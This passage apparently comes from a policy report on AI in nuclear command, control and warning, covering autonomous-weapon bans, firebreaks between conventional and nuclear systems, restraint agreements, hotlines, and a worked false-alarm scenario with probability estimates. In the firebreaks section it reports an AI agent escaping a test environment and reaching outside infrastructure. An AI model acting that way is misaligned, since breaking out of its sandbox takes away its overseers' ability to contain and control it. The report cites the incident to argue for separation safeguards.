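Strict standards can also delay useful software. NTI (2025) lists greater confidence in warnings as a possible benefit of AI and other new technologies, and argues that nuclear modernisation should emphasise innovation instead of replacing cold-war systems with similar ones. A new warning model could run beside the old system for several years but be unable to raise an alarm by itself. That would cost more than a quick replacement, but officers would learn how often the two disagreed.

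Su and colleagues also suggest a shutdown mechanism for nuclear AI, similar to the one technology companies promised in 2024 for models whose risks became intolerable. Shutting down is the safe response to a failure in software that could help launch a weapon, but it may not be for warning software, because officers whose screens go blank in a crisis could think that an enemy has blinded them. They would need a simpler system to fall back on and regular practice in using it.

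An international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems would remove some risks entirely. Su and colleagues see it as a fairly easy early goal, partly because no such system is thought to be in operation yet. They say the ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry a nuclear weapon, since a state could otherwise classify an armed drone as conventional. Inspectors could count drones and look for warheads, but the owner could change the software after they left. The ban would also require Russia to give up or redesign Poseidon, which would be a large concession.

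The Rome Declaration, adopted by an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts in July 2026, calls for a broader treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. Negotiators would first have to define "reckless", since few governments would describe their own plans that way.

### Separating nuclear from conventional systems

Separation addresses entanglement directly by making it harder for a conventional attack or error to reach nuclear forces. In software, this means limiting what can pass between networks. Gryazin calls for layered "firebreaks" to stop AI tools from reaching data or functions outside their authorised role. He cites an OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. The incident is a good reason not to rely only on assurances about how a model will behave, though it does not show that AI could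 break into a nuclear command system.

Kimball proposes technical talks among nuclear-armed states on automated firebreaks that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might, for instance, let a conventional targeting program send a report to a nuclear headquarters but prevent the program from changing the headquarters' map. An officer would have to read the report and enter the change. This would slow the spread of both errors and correct information about a real attack.

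Physical separation is more expensive, but the United States has already done it with some of its bombers. Satellites are harder to separate because conventional and nuclear forces need much of the same data about missile launches.

In a hypothetical example, a country can afford six warning satellites and needs at least two to keep a useful watch. It can use all six for both conventional and nuclear missions, or reserve three for nuclear warning.

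| Arrangement | Chance of losing each satellite | Chance that at least two survive |
|---|---|---|
| Six shared satellites | 50% | 89% |
| Three nuclear-only satellites, enemy spares them | 10% | 97% |
| Three nuclear-only satellites, enemy attacks them | 50% | 50% |

Giving nuclear warning its own satellites makes it safer only if the enemy chooses to spare them. An enemy that wants to blind its opponent before a nuclear attack would know which satellites to target, and the opponent would have fewer spares. The enemy also has to believe that the satellites are nuclear-only, and it can't see which headquarters receives a satellite's data the way it can see the fins that mark a converted B-52.

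### Restraint around submarines, satellites and command links

Su and colleagues doubt that states will accept blanket bans on useful weapons, so they also suggest limits on behaviour. They cite two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. The 1989 agreement covered interference with command networks if it could injure people or damage equipment. A modern version could set rules for AI-supported operations near nuclear forces.

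They are particularly concerned about undersea encounters involving missile submarines. They suggest talks on safe conduct for underwater drones and other AI-enabled conventional forces. These talks could build on a voluntary 2014 code for unplanned encounters at sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have all joined. One possible rule would keep drones a certain distance from the ports that missile submarines use, making it harder to follow a submarine from the moment it leaves.

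The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG), which includes former Russian and Western officials, wants more openness about anti-satellite weapons and their testing. EASLG (2026) also supports rules to avoid unintended escalation involving dual-role systems.

A government will usually notice if an enemy destroys its satellite or radar, though it may not know who carried out a cyberattack. Submarine tracking is much harder to check, because a navy that does it well goes undetected. The United States would also give up some of its conventional advantage by keeping away from Chinese submarines.

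Such promises would be hardest to keep in a war. Rules that prevent collisions between navies at peace may not restrain a commander whose ships are under missile attack, especially if the enemy is using the protected satellite to find them. A promise to spare satellites that serve only nuclear warning would be easier to keep, which is another reason to consider separation and restraint together.

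### Hotlines, notifications and talks on doctrine

Hotlines and advance notices are meant to prevent one government from misreading another's actions. Su and colleagues suggest bilateral hotlines for AI-related operations, which they think could be especially relevant for India and Pakistan. They cite the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and a communications link for cyber incidents that the United States and Russia agreed to in 2013. Gryazin wants states to test existing hotlines regularly and include AI incidents in their procedures.

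Gryazin also recommends that states give notice of exercises that involve autonomous or dual-role systems. The model is the Vienna Document, a European agreement under which states exchange military information and announce major activities in advance. Satellite images can help other states check whether an exercise matches its announcement, but they reveal much less about software. A state could therefore announce that an exercise will include drones and conceal how much the drones do without a remote pilot.

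Talks on doctrine could start with vocabulary. Berghofer says that "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian, and suggests that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty write a shared glossary. They could then explain in general terms how they prevent new technology from interfering with their command systems. Su and colleagues want each state to publish its policy on AI in nuclear forces.

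These measures cost little, but they don't force a government to tell the truth. A leader who calls to deny an attack provides almost no evidence, because an attacker would probably deny it too. A call is more useful if the caller offers something the other side can observe, such as an immediate halt to attacks on satellites. Callers must also be sure whom they are talking to. False AI-generated videos and other disinformation spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, and Su and colleagues recommend training officials to recognise such material.

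### A false warning while a satellite is under attack

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, are on the third day of a conventional war. B blinds one of A's satellites with a laser so that A's missile defences will miss B's conventional missiles. The satellite also serves A's nuclear warning system. A minute later, A's AI software mistakes fires at an oil depot for missile launches, because nobody has tested it with that satellite missing. It reports ten nuclear missiles with 95% confidence. If the missiles were real, they would land after 30 minutes, and A would have to order its silo missiles to launch by minute 21.

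The 95% is misleading. Half of the examples from which the software learned were simulated attacks, while real attacks are extremely rare. Suppose that such a report is 20 times as likely during an attack as without one. On an ordinary day of this war, A's leaders would put the chance of a nuclear attack at 0.1%, but the loss of the satellite raises it to 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The report then gives

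$$\frac{1}{49}\times 20 \approx 0.41, \qquad \frac{0.41}{1+0.41} \approx 29\%$$

At minute 7, a working radar that covers the missiles' path should detect them, but it detects nothing. If the radar misses only 5% of real attacks, this result reduces the odds of an attack to about 0.02, or a probability of about 2%.

| Time | Measure | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Years earlier | Fail-safe review and tests with missing sensors | Could expose the fault before the war |
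| Before the laser attack | Restraint, or a separate warning satellite that B spares | Keeps the initial estimate at 0.1%, so the same report would raise it only to 2% |
| Minute 1 | AI label and access to original readings | Officers can see that one satellite is missing and question the 95% |
| Minute 7 | Independent radar | Cuts the estimate from 29% to 2% |
| Minutes 7–21 | Several approvers | Gives more people a chance to notice the radar's silence |
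| Minutes 7–21 | Hotline | B can explain the laser attack and offer to stop it |

Other safeguards would not help in this crisis. Coded locks and the two-person rule for missile crews protect against unauthorised use, but here the order would come from A's lawful leaders. A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons would not apply either, because people would make the decision.

If the attack were real, the radar would probably confirm it at minute 7. Finding a second approver might take until minute 10, leaving 11 minutes to decide. The safeguards would therefore reduce A's ability to launch before impact without removing it.

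The false alarm becomes much more dangerous if B has also disabled the radar to protect its conventional missiles. A's leaders can then learn nothing from the radar's silence, and losing a second warning sensor may raise their estimate above 29%. A strict two-sensor rule would still forbid a launch from the silos. Leaders with submarines safely at sea could accept that and wait until minute 30 to see whether anything landed, but leaders who depended on the silos would be under strong pressure to break the rule at minute 21.
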